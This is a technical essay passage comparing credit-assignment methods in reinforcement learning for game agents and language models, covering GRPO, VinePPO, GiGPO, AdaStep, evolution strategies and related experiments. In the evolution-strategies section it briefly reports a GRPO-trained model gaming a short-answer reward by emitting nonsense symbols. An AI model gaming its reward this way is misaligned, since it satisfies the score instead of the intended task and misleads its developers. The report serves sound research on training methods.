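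Berner and colleagues tested whether the system played better when trained with a longer horizon. They defined the horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. They took a trained system with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original kept rising as the horizon increased, up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. They concluded that the method could accurately assign credit over those periods.

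The test shows that the system could use rewards several minutes away, but not how accurately it identified the actions responsible for them. A calculation from the published settings also shows that the final result counted for very little at the start of a game.

| Horizon | Where the developers used it | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Starting point of the test | about 1 in 3.3 million |
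| 6 minutes | Last setting of a second training run | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 14 minutes | Last setting of OpenAI Five | about 1 in 25 |

The second run, Rerun, started from scratch with the final version of the software and used about 20% as much computing. Its horizon never exceeded six minutes, but it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. So a system can learn to play a 45-minute game extremely well while its opening moves receive almost no direct credit for the win. Good early moves bring resources and a better position before the game ends, and the other rewards and the value function can reflect those gains.

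### AlphaStar and pressure on whole strategies

A system that only plays its current self can learn a strategy that beats that opponent but fails against others. To counter this, AlphaGo drew its opponents from a pool of earlier versions, and OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions. According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained a league of agents, each of which learned to beat certain subsets of the others, and reached a professional level.

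Jang explained in *Eric Jang* that a developer can't easily search ahead in StarCraft II as in Go, so the better moves for the network to learn have to come from another source. The developer freezes one opponent and uses an ordinary method such as PPO to train an agent, called a *best response*, only to beat that opponent. The developer repeats this against several opponents and then trains one policy to reproduce what the best responses would do. The combined policy has to do well against the whole range of opponents.

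In a simplified example, the mix of opponents determines whether training makes a strategy more or less common. Suppose an early attack wins 70% of games against players who build up their economy first, and 30% against players who prepare a defence. If 80% of the opponents build up their economy, the attack wins 62% of its games. This is above the baseline of 50%, so training makes the attack more common. The league then trains best responses to it, and soon 80% of the opponents prepare a defence. The attack now wins only 38% of its games, which is below the baseline, so training makes it rarer.

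The agent may have carried out the attack equally well in both cases, so no single move explains the difference. The league changed how much credit the whole strategy received by changing the agent's opponents. Within each game, the agent could still learn by an ordinary policy gradient.

AlphaGo Zero used a simpler method that compared whole strategies without identifying which moves had improved. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55%. In 400 games between equal players, 55% is two standard errors above an even score, so the rule filtered out most lucky results.

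We can't tell how much of AlphaStar's strength came from its league, because it also learned from statistics about human games and it too had a value function. During training, the value function received information that the game hid from the player, such as what the opponent was doing out of sight. Berner and colleagues noted that this had improved AlphaStar's training. Because AlphaStar's training combined the league with finer credit for single decisions, it doesn't show that comparing strategies can replace that finer credit.

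Jang counted OpenAI's Dota system as another example of learning from best responses. That description fits AlphaStar better, because Berner and colleagues had the Dota system play with its latest policy rather than an average over several.

### What the games provided

These projects were engineering efforts, so they are better evidence of which combinations worked than of which parts were necessary. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen many details, some of them large, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because full experiments would have been too expensive. Only AlphaGo's policy network came close to a test of equal credit alone. It improved a great deal, but its developers still added a value function and search to beat professionals.

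Like Ataraxos, these systems practised in simulation, and OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of play. Its developers expected their methods to work in any zero-sum game between two teams if a computer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of the game at once. AlphaGo Zero also needed perfect knowledge of the rules, which each search used to work out the position after every possible move.

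The games' results were also clear. A computer can score a finished Go board without error, and a Dota 2 game ends when one team destroys the other's main building. But after the founder's ten years, people may still disagree about whether she succeeded.

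## Experiments comparing equal and finer credit in language models

Each game-playing project changed many parts of its system at once, so none isolated the effect of credit assignment. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can train the same model on the same tasks, once with equal credit and once with a separate estimate for each step, and compare the results. The equal-credit version usually uses GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other.

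### One number for every token

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, write GRPO's advantage like this:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers the question "Three pens cost £2. How much do 12 pens cost?" four times. An answer earns 1 if it ends with £8 and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | What the model wrote | Reward | Advantage of every token |
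|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × £2 = £8 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 12 × £2 = £24. No, that's too much. 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × £2 = £8 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × £2 = £6 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 × £2 = £24 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 1/2. Every reward is 1/2 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 1/2. A right answer therefore scores (1 − 1/2) / (1/2) = +1 and a wrong one scores −1. GRPO gives every token in an answer the answer's score.

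In answer 2, GRPO rewards the abandoned calculation as much as the correct one. In answer 3, it penalises a correct division because of a mistake in the next step. But the division appears in two right answers and one wrong one, so its credits add up to +1. The mistaken "12 × £2 = £24" appears in one right answer and one wrong one, so its credits add up to zero. Even with so few answers, the totals favour the better first step, though they don't penalise the bad one.

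Equal credit also doesn't change every token's probability equally. Training multiplies the advantage by the slope of the token's log probability. With the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, the slope with respect to the chosen token's score is 1 minus the token's probability. That is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.7 for one with a probability of 30%. GRPO therefore changes the model most where other tokens also had a substantial probability.

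Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one of the four answers is right, it gets +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If only one is wrong, it gets −1.73. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore largest on problems the model usually solves, where a failed answer probably contains many correct steps.

### Finer credit within a single answer

PPO, the older method, is supposed to give finer credit than GRPO because its value function estimates the expected reward from each point in an answer. In *VinePPO* (2025), Kazemnejad and colleagues tested these value functions on reasoning tasks. The estimates were often poor, and they were barely better than random guessing for comparing alternative next steps.

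GRPO dropped the value function and still did well. The finding about value functions suggests this may be because PPO's credit for single steps was too inaccurate to help. GRPO's success could also mean that credit for single steps doesn't matter much.

*VinePPO* replaces the value function with direct measurement. The learner has the model finish a partial answer several times and counts how often it succeeds. Suppose 4 of 10 continuations succeed from just before a step, and 9 of 10 from just after it. The step raised the estimated chance of success from 40% to 90%, so it gets an advantage of +0.5.

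Ten continuations from each point are too few to detect small effects, because the standard error of that difference is about 18 percentage points. Yet measuring every step of a 20-step answer this way requires generating about as much text as 100 more attempts with equal credit, if the average continuation is half as long as the answer.

Kazemnejad and colleagues nevertheless reported that their method beat PPO and simpler alternatives on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition maths problems, in as little as a third of the training time. At the same accuracy on the training problems, it also scored higher than the other methods on new problems. This is good evidence that finer credit can be worth the extra computation on maths problems, where a model can easily restart from any point and a program can check the answer.

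Another approach takes less computation because it uses answers the learner has already sampled. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) arranges the answers to a prompt in a tree, where answers with the same opening words share a branch until they diverge. The success rate of all the answers below a branching point is an estimate of its value. If six answers begin the same way, then split into one branch of three that all succeed and another of three that all fail, the estimate goes from 50% to 100% on the first branch and to 0% on the second. The method can't distinguish between the steps of an answer after it has diverged from all the others.

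Tran and colleagues tested this method on two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using maths and medical questions. The models learned faster with it than with PPO or GRPO and reached higher accuracy in a similar amount of time.

Both methods judge each step in the order the model wrote it, which can give a step too little credit if its benefit depends on a later one. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the *Shapley value*, a game theory measure that averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join.

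Suppose a solution has two steps, setting up an equation and solving it. The chance of a right answer is 20% with neither step, 50% with only the first, 30% with only the second and 100% with both.

| Order | Credit for setting up | Credit for solving |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up, then solving | 50 − 20 = 30 points | 100 − 50 = 50 points |
| Solving, then setting up | 100 − 30 = 70 points | 30 − 20 = 10 points |
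| Average | 50 points | 30 points |

A step that adds nothing in any order gets zero credit, and SSVPO uses this to shorten the reasoning. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because 20 steps have about a million subsets. The measure is also questionable when a step uses an earlier result, since moving that step to the front may turn it into nonsense.

Li and colleagues compared their method with equal-credit methods, including GRPO, and with finer-credit methods, including *VinePPO*. Across seven benchmarks, they reported up to 11.6% higher accuracy and up to 18.1% fewer tokens. These are the best results, not averages. The method also removes useless steps, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better credit.

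### Extra credit for planning

None of these methods gives credit to a plan as a whole. HICRA, a 2025 method described in Zhang's survey, comes closest to testing that. Its developers found that models first learn routine skills, such as calculating correctly, and later learn strategic planning, such as dividing a problem into parts. HICRA therefore concentrates credit on the tokens that express a plan. According to Zhang, it did significantly better than training that treated all tokens alike.

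This supports the idea that high-level decisions deserve more attention, but HICRA doesn't determine whether the plan caused the result. A plan still gets positive credit when the answer is right and negative credit when it is wrong. HICRA makes that credit larger relative to the credit for routine tokens, which reduces the noise from tokens that matter less. It strengthens the way equal credit already teaches plans, and it has the same weakness if the model never tries the better plan.

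CARL, another method in the survey, trains agents by updating the model only on actions where it was uncertain what to do. In its developers' tests, it performed as well as training on every action, with 72% fewer updates. Assigning credit to most actions in those tasks was apparently unnecessary. Similarly, the developers of the Generals.io program found that they could train on only the moves with the highest advantage. As Zhang points out, though, uncertainty doesn't measure how much an action contributed, since a model can be confident about a disastrous choice.

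### Blame for wrong answers

Two findings from 2025 seem to conflict on how to treat failures. Zhu and colleagues found that a model can learn well from penalties for wrong answers alone. Deng and colleagues found that penalising every token of a wrong answer equally also suppresses its correct steps.

Both can be true. Suppose a model uses a sound approach half the time and a flawed one the other half. The sound approach leads to a right answer 60% of the time, and the flawed one 20%.

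| Training signal | How often the sound approach gets it | How often the flawed approach gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers only | 20% of attempts | 40% of attempts |
| Reward for right answers only | 30% of attempts | 10% of attempts |

With penalties alone, the flawed approach is penalised twice as often as the sound one, so the model moves towards the sound one. With rewards alone, the sound approach is rewarded three times as often as the flawed one. The difference is 20 percentage points in both rows, so the average update is the same. This follows from Williams's result about baselines, because scoring answers 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 only subtracts 1 from every reward.

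In practice, training with only penalties stops changing how the model answers a problem once it gets that problem right every time. But training with only rewards keeps strengthening whichever right answers the model happens to sample, and the model may gradually lose other good solutions.

The same example shows the damage that concerned Deng and colleagues. In 20% of attempts, the sound approach gets a penalty for a later mistake. Equal blame still works here, but the model would learn twice as fast if it could identify the later mistake and not penalize the approach, because the difference between the two approaches would be 40 points instead of 20.

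Equal blame is worse than wasteful if the model still carries out the sound approach badly. It pushes the model towards a flawed shortcut that happens to succeed more often, as it would with any plan that needs practice.

### What the final result mixes together

A language model working as an agent acts over many turns, for example by searching a website or running code, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. With more steps, there are more places where equal credit can be wrong. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, early in training on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. About 22% of steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, and about 65% of steps in successful attempts did not.

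Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, divide the signal that a turn receives from the final result into three parts:

result − average result = (starting position − average result) + advantage of the action + luck afterwards

The starting position is the expected result before the turn, and "luck afterwards" is the difference between the actual result and the result expected after the action. Suppose agents succeed in 40% of all attempts. One agent has nearly finished, with a 90% chance of success. A careless action cuts that chance to 70%, but the agent still succeeds.

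+60 points = +50 (good starting position) − 20 (careless action) + 30 (luck afterwards)

The careless action gets positive credit. Li and colleagues argue that such cases can reverse an update. This is true of a single attempt, but luck averages out over many attempts, and the starting position is the same for every action the agent could take there. If another action would always have succeeded, it gets +60 points on average and the careless one gets +30. Raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the other, so the model still learns to prefer the better one. Luck and the starting position add noise to the updates, which finer credit is meant to remove.

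RTPO starts with the last turn and works backwards. At each turn, it restores the situation, tries several responses and continues each one to the end. The responses all have the same starting position, so that term disappears. Li and colleagues reported improvements of 21.5% over methods that score whole attempts and 10.8% over other turn-level methods. RTPO needs to restore earlier states, so it suits simulators better than live websites.

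### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GiGPO, which Lang Feng and colleagues presented in 2025, removes the effect of the starting position without restoring an earlier state. Agents attempting the same task often reach identical situations, such as the same room or product page. GiGPO groups the actions that agents took in each shared situation and compares what happened afterwards.

Suppose three attempts reach the same kitchen, and every step of delay reduces the value of success by 5%.

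| Action in the kitchen | What happened | Value | Difference from the average of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the drawer | Succeeded 4 steps later | 0.81 | +0.34 |
| Opened the drawer | Succeeded 10 steps later | 0.60 | +0.13 |
| Opened the fridge | Failed | 0 | −0.47 |

GiGPO usually divides these differences by their standard deviation and adds them to the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. Opening the drawer therefore gets extra credit, and opening the fridge gets extra blame. GiGPO makes practical use of the condition behind Jia and colleagues' theorem, that different episodes pass through the same state.

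An agent can get the same observation in different situations. For example, an agent at the sink sees the same description whether or not it has already cooled the pot it is carrying. GiGPO would put both cases in one group, although the agent that has cooled the pot is much closer to finishing.

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO, GiGPO and their own method, AdaStep, on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments). The table shows success rates averaged over three random seeds. The ALFWorld results are for tasks similar to those in training.

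| Model | Tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | AdaStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld | 71.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop | 38.8% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 20.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | WebShop | 70.4% | 78.3% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 43.0% | 46.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 80.5% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
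| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

On ScienceWorld with the 7B model, AdaStep beat GiGPO by only half a point.

GiGPO's gain over equal credit ranges from nothing to 26 points, depending on the model and task. Some of that gain may come from the 5% discount or a similar one because, unlike GRPO, GiGPO rewards quick success, which helps when a task has a step limit.

These models still learned a lot from equal credit. Qwen3-4B solved 24% of the ALFWorld tasks before training and 78% after training with GRPO. GRPO also did much better than PPO on ALFWorld with all three models, which fits the finding in *VinePPO* that value functions for language models are often poor.

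GiGPO also can give an action positive credit only if some attempt that used it succeeded. Cheng and colleagues addressed this limitation with GraphGPO, which joins all the attempts at a task into one map of states and actions. It then measures each state's distance from the goal by the shortest route on the map, which can combine steps from different attempts.

Suppose one agent quickly reaches the right room and then gets stuck, while another wanders for a long time before reaching the same room and finishing the task. The map contains a short route that neither agent took, which joins the first agent's path to the room with the second agent's path from there. GraphGPO credits the first agent's early moves even though its attempt failed, whereas GiGPO would penalise them.

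With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Cheng and colleagues reported success rates on ALFWorld of 77.9% for GRPO, 90.9% for GiGPO and 92.7% for GraphGPO. GraphGPO's lead was larger on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where a 3B vision model scored 67.1% with GRPO, 76.9% with GiGPO and 87.0% with GraphGPO. Sokoban suits GraphGPO because every move has a predictable effect. If the effects were random, the shortest route on the map might include a step that worked only by luck.

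### How much to trust step credit

Comparing actions in the same state removes the effect of the starting position, but not the effect of luck afterwards. In an example from WebShop given by Wang and colleagues, an agent makes two attempts to buy meat snacks and selects the correct flavour on the same page each time. It finishes one purchase in 8 steps, but visits more pages in the other and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click a credit of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

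AdaStep reduces the weight of step credit when it is unreliable. It estimates how much of the variation in results at a state comes from the choice of action:

weight = variation between actions / (variation between actions + variation after the same action)

The table shows the weight for two actions that the model chooses equally often, ignoring any discount for delay.

| Success after action A | Success after action B | Weight |
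|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 |

AdaStep multiplies the step credit by this weight and then adds the GRPO advantage as before. In the meat snack example, the correct click gets +1.07 in the short attempt and +0.35 in the long one. These figures imply a weight of about 0.15.

Another task required placing a cooled pot on a stove. Four attempts cleaned the pot, which doesn't cool it, and one of them succeeded because of later actions. GiGPO gave the cleaning a credit of +4.13 once and −0.74 three times, totaling +1.91. AdaStep gave it +0.86 once and −0.56 three times, totaling −0.82. So in this group, GiGPO would have encouraged a useless action, while AdaStep would have discouraged it.

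The weight directs training towards the states where the choice of action matters most. Within a state, it shrinks useful information and luck by the same proportion, so it doesn't separate them. In the 60% and 40% case, the step credit almost disappears, although the better action is worth learning and enough attempts would reveal it. AdaStep relies on the GRPO advantage to teach that action.

AdaStep beat GiGPO in all nine comparisons and took only about 1% longer to calculate credit. But it can estimate a weight only for groups that contain at least two different actions with at least two results each. For the remaining groups it needs a default, and the choice of default matters a lot. On WebShop with the 7B model, AdaStep scored 82.4% when it kept the full step credit in those groups. It scored 77.0% when it used the average weight from other groups, slightly below GiGPO's 77.6%.

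*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, a different way to mix the two kinds of credit. GACA measures how surprising each response was, meaning how low a probability the model gave to the words it wrote. A response that is as surprising as the average response in its attempt gets 75% step credit and 25% equal credit. One that is at least twice as surprising as that average gets only step credit.

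The developers tested several mixtures on ALFWorld with a 1.5B model.

| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only equal credit | 85.9% |
| Only step credit | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.1% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA with its surprise scores shuffled within each attempt | 88.5% |

Step credit alone did no better than equal credit alone, but combining them helped a lot. But when Cheng and colleagues removed equal credit from GiGPO, its success rate hardly changed on ALFWorld or WebShop, though it fell from 76.9% to 62.5% on Sokoban. Step credit has nothing to compare when a state appears only once, whereas equal credit still provides some signal if the group contains both successes and failures.

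The GACA figures are uncertain because the developers trained only one model for each main result, tested it every five updates and reported the best version. They used the same procedure for the other mixtures, but we don't know how much a second training run would have changed any of the scores. The shuffled version scored about four points lower than a fixed mixture with nearly the same average weight. Putting the weights on the wrong steps might have caused that gap, but so might ordinary variation between runs.

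GACA's developers compared it with other methods by quoting published scores, which can vary widely between papers. On WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B, they quoted 56.8% for GRPO and 67.4% for GiGPO from the GiGPO paper. Cheng and colleagues reported 71.4% for GRPO with the same model, so GRPO's equal credit scored higher in their paper than GiGPO's finer credit did in the GiGPO paper.

### A two-level critic and the echo trap

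Value functions may work better for agents if they score whole turns instead of single tokens. ArCHer, a 2024 method that Zhang describes as the pioneer of hierarchical credit for language agents, does this with two levels. The upper level is a value function that estimates the expected result of giving a response at a given point in the conversation. The lower level trains the model to choose each response's tokens, using the upper level's estimate as the reward.

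Suppose a conversation has 10 turns of 200 tokens each. A value function that learns from the change between one token and the next must pass the final result back through 2,000 steps to reach the start, while ArCHer's upper level needs only 10. The upper level can also learn from stored attempts, so it needs fewer new ones.

Zhang reports that ArCHer learned multi-turn tasks on which PPO with a single final reward failed. ArCHer's upper level scores responses one at a time and doesn't compare complete plans, so the result supports turn-level credit more than strategy-level credit.

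"RAGEN", a paper about a framework for training agents, reports a failure called the "echo trap", in which agents began to repeat themselves during training, for example by repeatedly calling the same tool with the same inputs. Zhang's explanation is that credit for the whole attempt is too noisy to distinguish useful exploration from repetition. An action that appears ten times in a successful attempt is rewarded ten times, even if once would have been enough.

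That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the same action also gets penalised ten times when an attempt fails. Equal credit doesn't always lead to the echo trap. Cheng and colleagues found that GRPO's success rate rose clearly during training on all three of their benchmarks. Zhang also treats the trap as a possible failure that one study observed, not a general law.

### When every attempt fails

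Finer credit can't help much if the learner has no successes. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B at several long tasks early in training. The model failed in 96.5% of the attempts, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. GRPO and GiGPO learn nothing from such a group because every action led to the same result, and GraphGPO's map has no route to the goal.

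Human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts gave a useful signal, for example by carrying out a valid command or making measurable progress. This is much higher than the 22% that Cheng and colleagues found, because it also counts actions that worked without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

To use this information, TRCA has a language model write a checklist for each type of task before training. During training, a step earns points if it reveals relevant information or completes part of the task, and loses points if it is invalid. One part of the reward counts each checklist item only the first time, so the agent can't earn more by repeating an achievement. With a 7B model, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported WebShop scores 6.0% to 12.6% above those of competing methods.

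These points are process rewards. They don't identify what caused the final result, because there was no success to explain. A gain from TRCA therefore supports giving agents more feedback, as Minsky and Newell proposed with their subgoals. The gain also depends on someone knowing what to put on the checklist.

### More attempts or finer credit

The experiments mostly favour finer credit, but nearly all come from papers introducing a new method. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. In an audited subset of 42, only 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents and groups of agents reported repeated training runs. The other 32 gave no evidence of how much their results would vary between training runs.

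Variation between training runs matters when gains are only a few percentage points. If the final score typically varies by 2 points between runs, the difference between two single runs varies by about 2.8. GACA led the best fixed mixture by 3.8 points. With that much variation, a new method that was no better than the old one would show a lead at least that large in about one of every eleven comparisons. Developers who try several versions and publish the best one would see such a lead more often.

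Weak baselines are another concern, as they were in the hidden-information game comparisons that Rudolph and colleagues repeated. With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, Cheng and colleagues reported a PPO score of 80.4%, while Wang and colleagues reported 43.2%. The test sets or settings may differ, but the gap is far larger than most of the gains developers report for finer credit. Zhang declined to rank the methods because the papers use different models, data, budgets and tests.

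The survey also found no systematic answer to whether, with a fixed amount of computing, it is better to collect more attempts and give every step equal credit or to collect fewer attempts and assign credit more precisely. This is the most important question for the part of the dispute about computing requirements. Zhang guesses that more attempts may be better for short reasoning problems and finer credit for long agent tasks.

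Some methods assign finer credit with almost no extra computation. In each round of GraphGPO's training, collecting the attempts took 217 seconds and updating the model took 74, while building the map and calculating credit from it took about 0.13 seconds. GiGPO, AdaStep and GACA also reuse existing attempts and add almost no computation. If these methods' gains hold up in repeated runs, developers have little reason not to use them wherever attempts pass through the same states.

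Sampling extra continuations uses computing that could go to ordinary attempts. *VinePPO* still did better on maths problems when methods were compared by training time, which is some evidence against Zhang's guess about short tasks. That result doesn't show whether the advantage would hold for much longer answers, where there are more steps to measure and each continuation takes more computing.

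In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues discarded any group of attempts that all succeeded or all failed and sampled again, up to ten times. This raised GiGPO's score on ALFWorld from 90.9% to 96.4%. Switching from GiGPO to GraphGPO instead raised it to 92.7%, and doing both raised it to 98.4%. Better attempts helped more than better credit in this experiment, but the resampling used extra computing, and Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the two changes with equal computing.

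A direct test would train the same model with the same budget, vary the split between making attempts and assigning credit, and repeat each run at several task lengths. It would also need tasks harder than ALFWorld's, because Wang and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, a much larger model, solved 96% of those without any training on them. According to Zhang, researchers have tested these credit methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more.

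## Methods that judge or review a whole attempt

Scoring every step gets harder as attempts get longer, so some researchers evaluate the whole attempt instead. One approach is to try many slightly different versions of a policy and move towards those that do well. Another is to have a language model read the record of an attempt and work out what went wrong.

### Scoring variants of the whole policy

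Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks without crediting any move. The team worked at OpenAI and included Sutskever. Each update of an *evolution strategy* has three steps:

1. The program makes many copies of the network and adds small random numbers to the weights (parameters) of each copy.
2. Each variant plays a complete episode and receives a score.
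3. For each weight, the program multiplies every variant's random number by that variant's score, averages the results, and moves the weight by a small multiple of that average.

This example has only two weights and four variants, and measures each score against the average of 0.40.

| Variant | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
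| B | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

For weight 1, the average product of change and difference is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15. For weight 2, it is (0.20 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.20)/4 = 0.05. Both weights increase, and weight 1 increases three times as much.

The mathematics is the same as in REINFORCE, except that the learner's only random choice in each episode is its weights. Choosing a whole policy this way is like the earlier choice between plan A and plan B, where the number of later moves didn't affect how many episodes the learner needed.

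Salimans and colleagues argued that long episodes add less noise to an evolution strategy than to a policy gradient method, because an evolution strategy draws its random numbers once, however long the episode lasts. The variance of a policy gradient update usually grows with the number of moves. This comparison assumes that scores vary about equally under both methods. Longer episodes still take more computing, because every variant has to finish one.

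The noise depends instead on the number of weights and variants. If only one weight affects the score, the calculation is the same as for one decisive move among many, with weights in place of moves and variants in place of episodes. A network with a billion weights would then need about a billion variants for the signal to equal the noise.

Real networks may need far fewer attempts than their number of weights suggests. Salimans and colleagues pointed out that giving a model every input twice doubles its number of weights without making the problem harder, so the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. Even so, on most Atari games, their method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard policy gradient method with a value function to reach the same final performance.

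### Evolution on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over the models, evolution raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, PPO by 17.9 and GRPO by about 21. In most cases, evolution needed less than 20% as many attempts to match the other methods' final accuracy.

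Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce nonsense symbols, which were short enough to earn a high reward, unless the researchers also penalised it for moving too far from the original model. Evolution produced no such answers. The researchers suggested, without direct evidence, that evolution searches for a region of good weights, and that a single trick is less likely to work throughout a region.

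They also suggested that superintelligence might require evolution because evolution needs no process rewards. But standard GRPO doesn't need them either, and a win on Countdown doesn't show that other methods must fail at harder tasks.

Two later comparisons were less favourable to evolution. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' evolution code with GRPO on two small models and four sets of maths and reasoning problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by 3 or 4 points. With the smaller model on Countdown, GRPO scored 37.6% and evolution 15.2%. Abdi and colleagues thought that different settings or a different version of GRPO might explain why their results contradicted the earlier ones.

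Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution scored slightly higher than GRPO on all four of their tasks when it ran for 300 updates. On Countdown, for example, evolution scored 78.6% and GRPO scored 74.5%. But when they trained one model on the four tasks in turn, 300 updates per task badly damaged what it had learned from earlier tasks, so they reduced the number to 100.

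Both teams found that evolution changed the weights far more than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues explained this as a random walk in the many weights that hardly affect the task:

(size of the drift)² = (step size)² × number of weights × number of updates / number of variants

With their step size of 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 updates and 30 variants, this gives a drift of about 87. They measured a total change of 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. Nearly all of the change was therefore noise, but the small useful part was enough to match GRPO's accuracy. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that changing 13 numbers can greatly improve a model's maths scores. If only a few directions matter for a task, a learner can do well even while its weights change randomly in all the others.

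The wandering can damage other skills. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, performance on Countdown levelled off after about 200 updates, but accuracy on an older common-sense test kept falling, eventually by about 10%. Accuracy on that test stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller loss on a general knowledge test, from 77.5% to 73.8%, and a gain of 2.2 points on an instruction-following test.

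In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether evolution has an advantage in longer episodes. They trained a 4B model on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The model filled at most one cell per turn and received feedback only on whether it had solved the whole puzzle. The table shows how many puzzles it solved after training.

| Empty cells | PPO | GRPO | Evolution |
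|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 0% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

Evolution led only on the longest puzzles, as the theory predicts, and it used about as much computing as GRPO. But there were only 32 test puzzles of each length, so its lead amounts to four puzzles. The evolution method in the table also made its random changes smaller during training, and without that refinement it scored 42.7% on the longest puzzles, barely ahead of GRPO. Puzzles with more empty cells may also be harder for reasons other than length.

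The number of variants also matters. The 4B model solved 10% of the longest puzzles before training. After training with the plain method, it solved 3% with 8 variants and 23% with 16. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern on school maths problems. A 0.5B model got worse late in training with 8 or 16 variants but kept improving with 32 or 64, while larger models were less sensitive to the number of variants.

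Evolution therefore still leaves a credit assignment problem, which is to work out which weights, rather than which moves, were responsible for a score. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that each variant changes every weight at once but returns a single number.

### Gwern's case for a slow check

The essayist Gwern Branwen accepts that learning only from final results is extremely wasteful. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, he imagines running a company whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That is one bit of information about billions of decisions, so nobody can tell whether the company failed because of its accountant, its location or a new regulation. But if many companies make different choices, the good choices will be more common among the survivors.

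Faster methods learn using intermediate measures or a model of the world. PILCO, one method that Gwern discusses, learns a model of its environment and can balance a pole on a moving cart after about 10 attempts, while policy gradients can struggle to do so in 10,000. But if the model or measure is wrong, a fast learner quickly gets better at the wrong thing. Gwern concludes that a slow outer process that judges only real results has to constrain the fast inner process.

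His clearest AI example is a DeepMind system for playing capture the flag in the video game Quake. During games, each agent learned from points it received for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect many points and still lose, so the system also compared 30 agents by whether they won. It replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones, and what it copied included the settings for how many points each event was worth.

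Gwern sees pain as a similar check in people. It works better than an artificial warning because a person can't turn it off. Researchers built gloves and socks for patients who couldn't feel pain, to warn them when they were about to injure themselves. The patients ignored the warnings, and when the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again.

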